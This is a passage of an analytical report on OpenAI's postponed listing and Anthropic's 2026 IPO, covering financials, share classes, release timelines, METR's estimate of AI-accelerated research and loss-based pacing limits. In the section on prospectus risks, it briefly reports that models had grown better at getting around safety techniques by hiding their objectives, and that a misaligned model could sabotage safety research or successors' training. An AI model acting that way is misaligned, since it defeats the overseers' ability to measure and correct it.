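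This weak demand came too late to have caused the September decision, but it suggests that OpenAI's advisers were right in June to worry about investors' interest. OpenAI struggled in December to find enough buyers at $1.25tn, but that price was nearly 50% above the March valuation and well above the $1tn that Altman had wanted.

OpenAI expects to burn $40bn of cash in 2027. At that rate, $11bn would last just over three months and $20bn would last six. It also has whatever remains of the money it raised in March. But if it relied on $20bn rounds, it would have to satisfy investors twice a year, half as often as a listed company publishes its results.

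### Which pressures remain

Staying private spares OpenAI quarterly reports, analysts' forecasts and a public share price. At the end of November its revenue was running at about $50bn a year, nearly 20% below its own target for the quarter. A listed company's shares could have fallen sharply on such news. In this case, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* that other AI companies' shares fell. This protection could matter for safety, since Caskey and Ozel found more injuries at companies that only just met their forecasts.

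Albergotti (2026), in *The real reason not to IPO*, recalled that OpenAI and Anthropic were once essentially research laboratories, with no revenue models or Wall Street analysts to worry about. Staying private limits OpenAI's exposure to analysts, but it can't make the company a research laboratory again. OpenAI has taken more than $180bn from investors, and it owes its suppliers the same payments for computing whether or not it lists. Its rivals are also just as much of a threat, and Anthropic now has the money from its own listing.

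Some of the pressure from public shareholders reaches OpenAI through its backers. SoftBank, which is listed, expected to have invested about $65bn in OpenAI by October, and its shares fell 13% in a day after the June report that OpenAI might delay its listing. A large private investor can also have more influence than a small public shareholder. For example, OpenAI would have to take it seriously if an investor who had promised $5bn of a $20bn round threatened to withdraw.

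A delay means employees must wait longer to sell their shares freely. In June Altman announced a sale in which staff could sell shares at $687.69 each. Staff at a private company usually depend on such arranged sales, so management decides when they can sell. Until they can sell, they have the same reason not to criticise a release as staff under a lock-up.

The law does little to explain why Altman would need to keep OpenAI private to put safety ahead of profit. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its public purpose whether or not it is listed. A listing would make it easier for shareholders to sue them for failing to do so. While OpenAI is private, shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of it, worth $25bn at the latest valuation. After a listing, $2m of shares would be enough. Investors who wanted faster growth could use this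 right, as could those who thought the board was neglecting safety.

Preparing for a listing has also exposed OpenAI to some of the pressure early. On 3 December its president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that the company's most important measure would be "time-discounted revenue", the value today of expected future sales, instead of weekly users. If the discount rate were 10% a year, $100m of sales two years away would count as about $83m now. Safety work that leads to no sales would add nothing to this measure, whatever the discount rate, unless managers gave it credit for customers it helped to keep.

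Brockman also asked staff to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it and to plan most projects over about six months. OpenAI would still make some long-term investments, such as using AI to develop drugs. Its most sustained investment would be in keeping its reasoning models at the frontier, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026).

But he also told staff to resist pressures that "get in the way of the mission", while accepting those that come with running a disciplined business, according to *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026). The memo concerned business targets, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI's safety work. It is better evidence that a company can feel the pressure of a listing months before it sells shares to the public.

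### What outsiders cannot see

As a private company, OpenAI can choose which financial figures to share. Investors had become frustrated with how little they could learn about its accounts, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*. In September, OpenAI told them that its annualised revenue (a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year) would be $50bn, nearly $20bn less than it had told them a month earlier.

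An advertising figure from December shows how misleading this kind of number can be. Friar said that OpenAI's advertising had reached an annual rate of $3bn, which she calculated by multiplying the $8.2m that advertisers spent on Cyber Monday, a one-day shopping event, by 365. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s ‘leader in waiting’ Greg Brockman on going public* that Friar warned she didn't want to "oversell it". In a prospectus, OpenAI would have to report its actual sales.

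Without a listing, the public loses less information about safety than about finance. OpenAI already publishes its safety framework and admits outside assessors, and a prospectus need not say how much a company spends on safety research. But a prospectus would have to describe any incident or investigation that was material to investors. OpenAI's draft, which the SEC has but the public can't read, may already contain such descriptions.

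At the start of December, the latest reports put the listing in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes). At a Fortune conference on 8 December, Brockman said that OpenAI would go public when it decided the time was right, and that 2027 was "most likely". Anthropic's shares began trading 24 days after it published its prospectus. On the same schedule, OpenAI could keep its prospectus private until early June 2027 and still list by the end of that month.

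## Anthropic's listing in November 2026

Anthropic went public in autumn 2026, when OpenAI chose not to. It published its prospectus on 26 October, added third-quarter results on 2 November and began trading on 19 November. The prospectus contains the first detailed public financial accounts of an American frontier lab that does little besides AI. It also describes who could stop Anthropic from releasing or withholding a model.

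### What Anthropic told investors about the dangers

About 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages deal with risks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern.

Some of the warnings are about Anthropic's own research. Claude does a growing share of the company's coding and research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of its successors. Anthropic also wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure their alignment as a result.

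Companies often list remote dangers to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning in a prospectus doesn't show that the company thinks the danger is likely. But METR, from outside the company, had reached a similar view six days before the filing. It doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk.

Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, so the victims would bear much of the remaining cost. Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and argued that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. The filing has this imbalance because the law requires a company to disclose what matters to investors.

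Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He read the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and thought Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had given self-improvement as his first reason for slowing down. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic wants a limit on every lab but expects to fall behind if it alone obeys one. Mowshowitz interpreted the filing this way, concluding that Anthropic would admit evaluators on its own but would pace development only if the whole industry did.

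A week after the first filing, Anthropic added a sentence telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Meeting the definition would trigger extra safety rules. Nothing public shows why Anthropic added the sentence, but a company that sold shares without disclosing this and then met the definition a few weeks later would risk lawsuits. This is the clearest sign so far that a listing can lead a lab to disclose information about safety as well as finances.

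The prospectus also revealed that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had demanded information from Anthropic in October, partly about product safety. Anthropic would not have had to disclose the demand if it had stayed private.

### Sales that Anthropic gave up

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that, as a public benefit corporation, it doesn't exist only to make them money. Its past choices are better evidence of what that means in practice.

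Anthropic's most expensive choice was probably refusing to let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump announced in February that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could put off other customers, whoever wins.

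A safety measure may also have reduced Anthropic's sales. Mowshowitz attributed the company's weaker growth in the third quarter partly to its 30-day retention of Fable customers' data, along with several unpopular Claude models and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. The effect of the retention rule alone is unknown.

These cases show that Anthropic will turn down some revenue on principle. But neither case required it to fall behind in capability, which is what the labs fear most about slowing down.

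### Why the reported losses differ so much

Anthropic's revenue was $41m in 2023, $386m in 2024 and $4.6bn in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). In 2026, its revenue in a single quarter exceeded the total for 2025. The first-quarter figures below come from subtracting second-quarter figures from half-year totals.

| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
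|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7bn | – | −$1.7bn |
| Second quarter | $11.6bn | 144% | +$1.0bn |
| Third quarter | $17.0bn | 47% | −$0.6bn |

Press reports also gave net losses, which were far larger, at $41.97bn for 2025 and $80.75bn for the first half of 2026. These losses come mostly from how accountants treat convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares.

Suppose an investor lends a company $1bn in return for a note that converts into shares now worth $1bn. If the company's value triples, the shares are worth $3bn, and the company may have to record the extra $2bn as a loss, even though it has no less money to spend. The recorded loss grows as the company's value rises. Existing shareholders do bear a real cost, because the lender gets shares worth three times the loan.

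According to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026), such changes in value accounted for about $72.4bn of the half-year loss. The cash-flow statement lists another $8.72bn of non-cash charges on other financial instruments. Together, the two amounts slightly exceed the net loss. The business itself lost $693m in those six months, but its operations brought in $3.93bn more cash than they used, partly because of when customers paid and when bills fell due.

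The $42bn loss in 2025 must also be largely an accounting effect. Mowshowitz reckons that Anthropic had raised $141bn and still had $131bn, so it had used up only about $10bn in its entire history.

The third-quarter operating loss had more to do with competition between AI labs. Anthropic blamed it mainly on $5.0bn of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing booked years ahead, and on $2.0bn of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4bn.

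### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4bn over roughly two decades, almost all of it for computing and infrastructure. Its commitment to Google's cloud business grew from $114.5bn in the October filing to $121.3bn in the amendment a week later. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic owed a total of at least $269bn to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also resell its models.

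Its customers have promised much less. Usage-based sales supplied 80% of revenue in the first half of the year, and much of Anthropic's revenue comes without a long-term commitment. Anthropic must pay for some of its computing even if it doesn't use it. One equipment lease costs $125.2bn over five years, or about $25bn a year, which is 37% of annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Missing certain payments could also put Anthropic in default on its other agreements, Franzen reported.

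### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate ownership from control. The table is based on Anthropic's prospectus and Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
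| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' 50.1% stays the same however many shares Anthropic issues. It lapses only when fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, the Class F share follows the split among Class A shareholders. Even then the founders would have a large say, because they own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, more than investors bought in the offering.

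The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to help protect the founders from outside shareholders. That protection also makes it harder for outsiders to correct a founder who wants to move too fast, a danger the Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to address.

The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic. Four of its five seats are filled. The trustees are Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. In its prospectus, Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have, but none of the four built a career in it. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body rather than an AI safety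 body.

The trustees can't order Anthropic to delay a model, because the prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or daily management. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors, as Popular AI (2026) explained in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The board supervises the executives, who decide when to release a model.

An empty seat can weaken this power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October the trust had filled only three of its four places on the seven-seat board. The other three directors were Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and a director elected by investors. Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie, so the trust's directors could not have imposed a delay on him by themselves, even though the trust had the right to choose most of the board.

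By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. The agreement governing the trust was still private in October, so outsiders could not check exactly what would remove the trust's powers.

### If the board delayed a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that it expects to bring in $5bn a quarter, and the board holds it back for six months because the safety test results are worrying. Shareholders expect the delay to lose the company $10bn of sales and demand that it release the model.

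Public investors can't vote the directors out, even if they all vote the same way. The trust chooses most of the board, and the founders' votes normally decide the other seats. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that they generally won't be able to affect the outcome of any vote.

Shareholders could sue over how the board balanced its duties if they held $2m of stock, which is only about 24,000 shares at the listing price. Winning would be much harder, because under Delaware law directors of a public benefit corporation meet this duty if they are well informed, have no personal interest in the decision, and choose something that a person of sound judgement could approve. A board that had seen worrying test results should easily meet that standard.

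A lawsuit over disclosure would be more dangerous. If executives had told investors that the model was on schedule when they knew it had failed its tests, people who bought shares at the higher price could claim damages. Anthropic could avoid such a lawsuit by announcing the delay, because the claim would be based on the executives' silence about it.

Shareholders' simplest option is to sell. A lower share price would reduce what Anthropic raises per share in its next sale and make its founders and employees less wealthy, though it wouldn't affect the cash the company already has. Acting together, the founders and employees could overrule the trust. Public investors might therefore get their way by making the delay expensive for people who do have votes.

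Suppliers may have more power over Anthropic than any public shareholder. Google's Class N shares carry no votes, but Google also sells computing capacity to Anthropic. If the delay left Anthropic short of cash, it might have to ask suppliers for easier terms, and they could ask for something in return.

The structure would do less to prevent a hasty release. If the executives wanted to release a model and the trust objected, the trust could replace directors, who could then replace the chief executive. That might take weeks, and customers would already have the model by then. OpenAI's history shows how hard such a power can be to use. Its board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, and he returned four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalled in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that most of the directors who had removed him then left.

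Employees might side with the trust instead. More people signed "Pacing the Frontier" from Anthropic than from any other lab, though about nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed.

### The sale and the first days of trading

Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share on 18 November, which made the basic offer worth $81.3bn. The banks' option later brought the total to $93.5bn. Existing shareholders sold only about 2% of the shares in the offering, so almost all of the money raised was new capital for the company.

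AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26.0bn of non-voting Class N shares at the same price, according to Anthropic. Most of them make chips, and Google and Microsoft rent out computing, so some of their money is likely to return to them as Anthropic buys chips and computing. Anthropic itself received about $117.6bn before fees, including the money from these sales.

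Trading opened on 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the offering price, and closed just above $97. Investors who bought at the opening price lost about 13% by the end of the day, while those who bought in the offering gained about 17%. If Anthropic could have sold all the shares in the offering at the closing price, it would have raised roughly $15bn more.

Amodei pledged that day that business pressure would not set the pace of Anthropic's work. The voting structure makes the pledge easier to keep, because shareholders can't remove him for disappointing results, but it also protects him if he breaks the pledge. Only the board could remove him, and his fellow founders choose some of its members.

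By 27 November the shares were trading at around $90 to $92, above the offering price but below the first day's close. Those prices come from *SEC Form 4* (Rao, 2026), the notice that senior executives file when they trade their own company's stock. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, used options to buy 830,000 shares at $1.30 each and sold them all for about $75m.

### More time, and more to lose

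The best argument for the listing is that the money gives Anthropic more time. Together with the $131bn that Anthropic already had, the proceeds come to about $249bn. Spread evenly over 20 years, its commitments would cost about $45bn a year, so the cash could cover more than five years of them without any sales. In practice the earlier years may cost more, and Anthropic also has to pay its staff. Even so, it could survive a delay of several months far more easily than OpenAI, which had secured only about $11bn of its new funding round by the start of December.

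However, Anthropic could already have afforded such a delay before it listed. The $131bn would have covered almost three years on the same assumptions, and its operations were bringing in cash. It went public because it wanted to expand, rather than because it needed the money to survive. Mowshowitz expects it to need more computing than it has ordered, and new contracts would use up the extra time.

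Anthropic also has to meet investors' expectations of growth, and these mattered even before the listing. Mowshowitz estimates that prediction markets lowered the company's expected value by around 4% after reports that third-quarter revenue had grown "only" about 45% in three months. Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that its revenue would not keep growing at past rates, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic files for Nasdaq listing and says revenue growth will slow* (2026). The warning may make a slower quarter less surprising. But if Caskey and Ozel's results for workplace injuries apply to AI labs, the risk to safety will be greatest when Anthropic can only just meet its forecast.

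After the sale, Rao still held, directly or indirectly, about 2 million shares and options on about 12.6 million more, so a $10 fall in the share price would reduce the value of his holdings by about $146m. He was able to sell eight days after trading began, whereas lock-ups commonly last 180 days. If ordinary employees could also sell that early, they would not have to stay quiet for six months to protect their savings.

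Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth almost $20bn at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. A founder who kept the pledge would still have about $4bn, and would remain very rich even if the share price halved. But the pledge doesn't remove the incentive to raise the price, because a founder who cares about the causes they support will want to give them more. It can also be easier to justify a risky release when the money will go to charity.

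### Whether investors priced in a slowdown

In May private investors valued Anthropic at $965bn. In November, two months after Amodei's essay calling for slower development, the public offering valued it at $1.5tn, an increase of more than 40% even excluding the new money. Investors evidently didn't expect his plan to ruin the company. But revenue had also grown quickly, so they might have paid more if he had never written the essay. Primack reported that there had been speculation in October about a valuation of $2tn. Anthropic's shares reached that level only briefly, when trading opened on the first day.

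The price could also have been high because investors thought pacing would raise profits. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.95bn in the first half of 2026, more than half of its operating expenses. If every lab trained new models more slowly, each could spend less without losing customers to the others. Suppose half of the $5.0bn Anthropic spent on short-term computing in the third quarter went into developing new models. Without that half, and with the same sales, its operating loss of $567m would have been a profit of about $1.9bn.

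Anthropic would save only part of its total computing bill, because it can let short-term rentals expire but must keep paying under its long contracts. It could use the spare capacity to serve more customers if there were enough demand for its existing models. A lab that slowed down alone would save as much on training as it would under an agreement covering every lab, but it could lose far more in sales. An investor might therefore welcome such an agreement but sell the shares of any company that slowed down alone.

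Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by itself, but Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, after the sale, so the offering price is a poor guide to what investors think of the delay. Their later reaction would also be hard to detect in the share price, because the direct cost of a short delay is small compared with the stock's ordinary movements. If investors discount future profits at 10% a year, pushing all of Anthropic's profits back by 12 months would reduce its $1.5tn value by about 9%, or $136bn. A six-week delay would reduce it by only about 1%, or 90 cents a share, as long as customers did not leave. By comparison, the stock fell more than $14 between the opening and the close on its first day of trading.

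## Whether development slowed after September 2026

Development did not visibly slow in the twelve weeks after Amodei's essay of 12 September. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released stronger models, and Anthropic's unreleased models pulled further ahead of the ones it sold. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run, but only from November, too late to delay any model released in 2026.

### Releases from June to December

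| Company | Model | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | 9 July |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | August |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 1 September |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | Late September |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | By late October |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | November |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon and Hydrogen | By 1 December |
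| xAI | Grok 4.7 | By 1 December |

For Google and xAI, the table gives a date by which outsiders had tested each model, so the releases came earlier. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Carbon first in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, and Gray Swan's tracker covered the other three models. These dates are too imprecise to show whether either company sped up or slowed down.

OpenAI released Astra 54 days after GPT-5.6, and GPT-6.2 about 75 days after Astra. The second gap would have been much shorter if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 in late September instead of holding it back on safety grounds. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 about two months after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 about three months after that, though it released Opus 5.5 in between. With only two intervals for each company, the longer second intervals could easily be due to chance.

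Release dates also reflect decisions labs made months earlier. A model that went on sale in November had probably finished most of its training before Amodei published his essay.

### What Anthropic had not released

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on three models that the company had kept for its own use. The table uses figures from his post as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*).

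| Month in 2026 | Best new model on sale | Score | Unreleased model's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1 | 174.6 | 175.8 | 1.2 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 177.4 | 181.8 | 4.4 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | 186.3 | 6.9 |

Anthropic had a stronger model in September than the one it released in November. The widening gap between its internal and released models would be expected if it slowed deployment but not development. However, no public evidence shows whether Anthropic kept these models back for safety or had not finished preparing them for customers.

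The unreleased models gained 6.0 points between August and September and 4.5 points over the following two months. Taken literally, that is a slowdown after the essay, but it is based on three models whose exact dates are unknown, and a model can be a few weeks early or late for many reasons. Overall, the unreleased models gained 10.5 points in about three months, while the Fable models took five months to gain 9.5.

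OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November that predicted text better than GPT-6.2 Astra. Kaplan had no capability score for it.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR tried to measure the speed of Anthropic's research directly. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing used for training, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the labs, though they give it free use of their models.

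METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is the AECI score, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that the older Claude models were better than their recorded scores, which would make later gains look faster than they were. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

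Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including recent unreleased models also raised the estimate, from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thought that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

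Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and the report states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That concern is fair, since details of a better training method would help every rival. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and list the kinds of evidence removed. It also warned that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, so even the full report might not settle the matter.

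METR's estimate also can't show whether Anthropic slowed down after 12 September, because it compares a year with the period before it, and only the last few weeks of that year came after the essay. It does show how fast the company was moving when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

### A threshold at exactly two

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling in the speed of AI progress, if AI probably caused it, as a threshold for its promises to delay. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a great deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

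*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a confidential version of the report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR used numbers from the confidential version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's main indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

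METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but said the models might already have crossed the threshold by then. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the full version.

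Nobody can reliably distinguish an acceleration of 1.97 from one of 2.03 when the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A rule that depends on that difference therefore leaves the decision to whoever interprets the data, which in August was only Anthropic. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it might imminently meet the definition.

Cotra also worked out what a doubling in the pace of progress would imply about researchers. A model's capability depends on how much computing is used to train it and how efficiently the training methods use that computing. If computing grows at its old rate, efficiency has to improve more than twice as fast as before to double the overall pace. Cotra estimates the necessary acceleration at 2 to 3 times, allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

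Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery without more experiments takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff informally put the figure at about twelve times.

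The result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour had two-thirds of the weight instead, a speed-up of 2 to 3 times would need only about 3 to 5 times the labour. The staff's guesses are weak support, since people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them.

### The labs' own measures

Anthropic had proposed other measures on 17 September, five days after Amodei's essay (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic published a snapshot of its own figures and planned to let embedded evaluators monitor them.

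How a lab divides its computing could be the most useful of these figures for judging a slowdown. A lab could announce a delay and still move more of its chips to capability research, so outsiders would need the same figures every few months to detect the change. Anthropic expected its numbers to shift if the labs coordinated on pacing, so they could be evidence that an agreement was having an effect.

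Some of Anthropic's earlier figures show how quickly AI was taking over research work. Tom's Hardware reported that in May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on research and expected Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027. Such forecasts assume that the last parts of a job are no harder to automate than the first.

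OpenAI (2026) published a more direct measure on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. It estimated that its agents, working without help, completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. These were tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The October rate ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to customers.

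A doubling in seven months is fast, but the two figures don't show what happened after September. Staff also choose which tasks to give the agents, so the 46% understates the progress if they handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, and overstates it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents fail. An agent that finishes half of the short tasks also doesn't double the speed of research, because people still have to check the work and do the rest.

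METR's tests of publicly available models support the same conclusion. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update of 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. This difficulty is a problem for any plan to limit the pace of development, because such a plan needs a measure that still works on the strongest models.

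### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He suggested that labs compare how well their models predict text at the end of pretraining. He also published OpenAI's results since GPT-3.5, although he admitted that they gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

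A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns "chocolate" a probability p. The loss on that token is −ln p, so it is 0.69 if p is 50% and 0.11 if p is 90%. The pretraining loss is the average of this loss over all the tokens in a text that the model has not seen before.

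Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures. Some of the sources call the loss "log-perplexity".

Pachocki wanted every developer to commit to a limit based on perplexity and other measurements. None would exceed it until people had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another model reads the reasoning an AI writes out as it works. Labs would then agree on a second limit, and so on. Altman supported the idea and thought it could also advance the goals of the White House Accord.

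The measure can still track improvement after models start getting every question on a benchmark right. A lab can also calculate it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. It might therefore give warning of dangerous abilities before anyone has designed a test for them.

Loss may also be a better guide to capability than the amount of computing used in training, for which California's and New York's AI laws both set a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to 机器之心, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier, and Kaplan thought a developer could stay at the frontier without ever crossing the threshold. A limit on loss would count progress from using computing more efficiently, because that progress lowers loss.

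### How close the limit might be

OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling about seven times as fast in about February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results, which showed the loss falling by roughly 0.022 a year before that point and by 0.156 a year after it.

Pachocki expected further transformative abilities once the loss reached 0.68 to 0.70, though he did not know what they would be. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. At the faster rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in early February 2027 and 0.68 in late March. At the old rate, reaching 0.70 would take about a year and a half, and reaching 0.68 would take more than two years. If Pachocki is right about the range, the labs may have only a few months to agree on a limit that takes effect before their models reach it.

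However, the faster rate is based on less than a year of models, which OpenAI tested on a small sample of its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's fear that the shape of the curve was a measurement artefact, but doubts it himself. OpenAI's capability scores also did not speed up nearly as much as its loss improved, which suggests that a given fall in loss does not always bring the same gain in ability.

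Comparing two labs is harder still because they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its average loss is 0.90. If the other uses 1,200 tokens, its average is 0.75. A rule against average losses below 0.80 would stop only the second, even though neither model is better.

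Labs could avoid this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead. They would also need to test on the same text, but each now uses its own private code. Anthropic's scores range from 0.313 for its first Claude model to 0.225 for the newest unreleased one, and they can't be compared with OpenAI's. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), only the slopes can be compared.

### Why Kaplan thinks loss is not enough

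*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve in return. Kaplan considered loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. The figures in 机器之心 for OpenAI's own models, listed here, show how much loss can leave out.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
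|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
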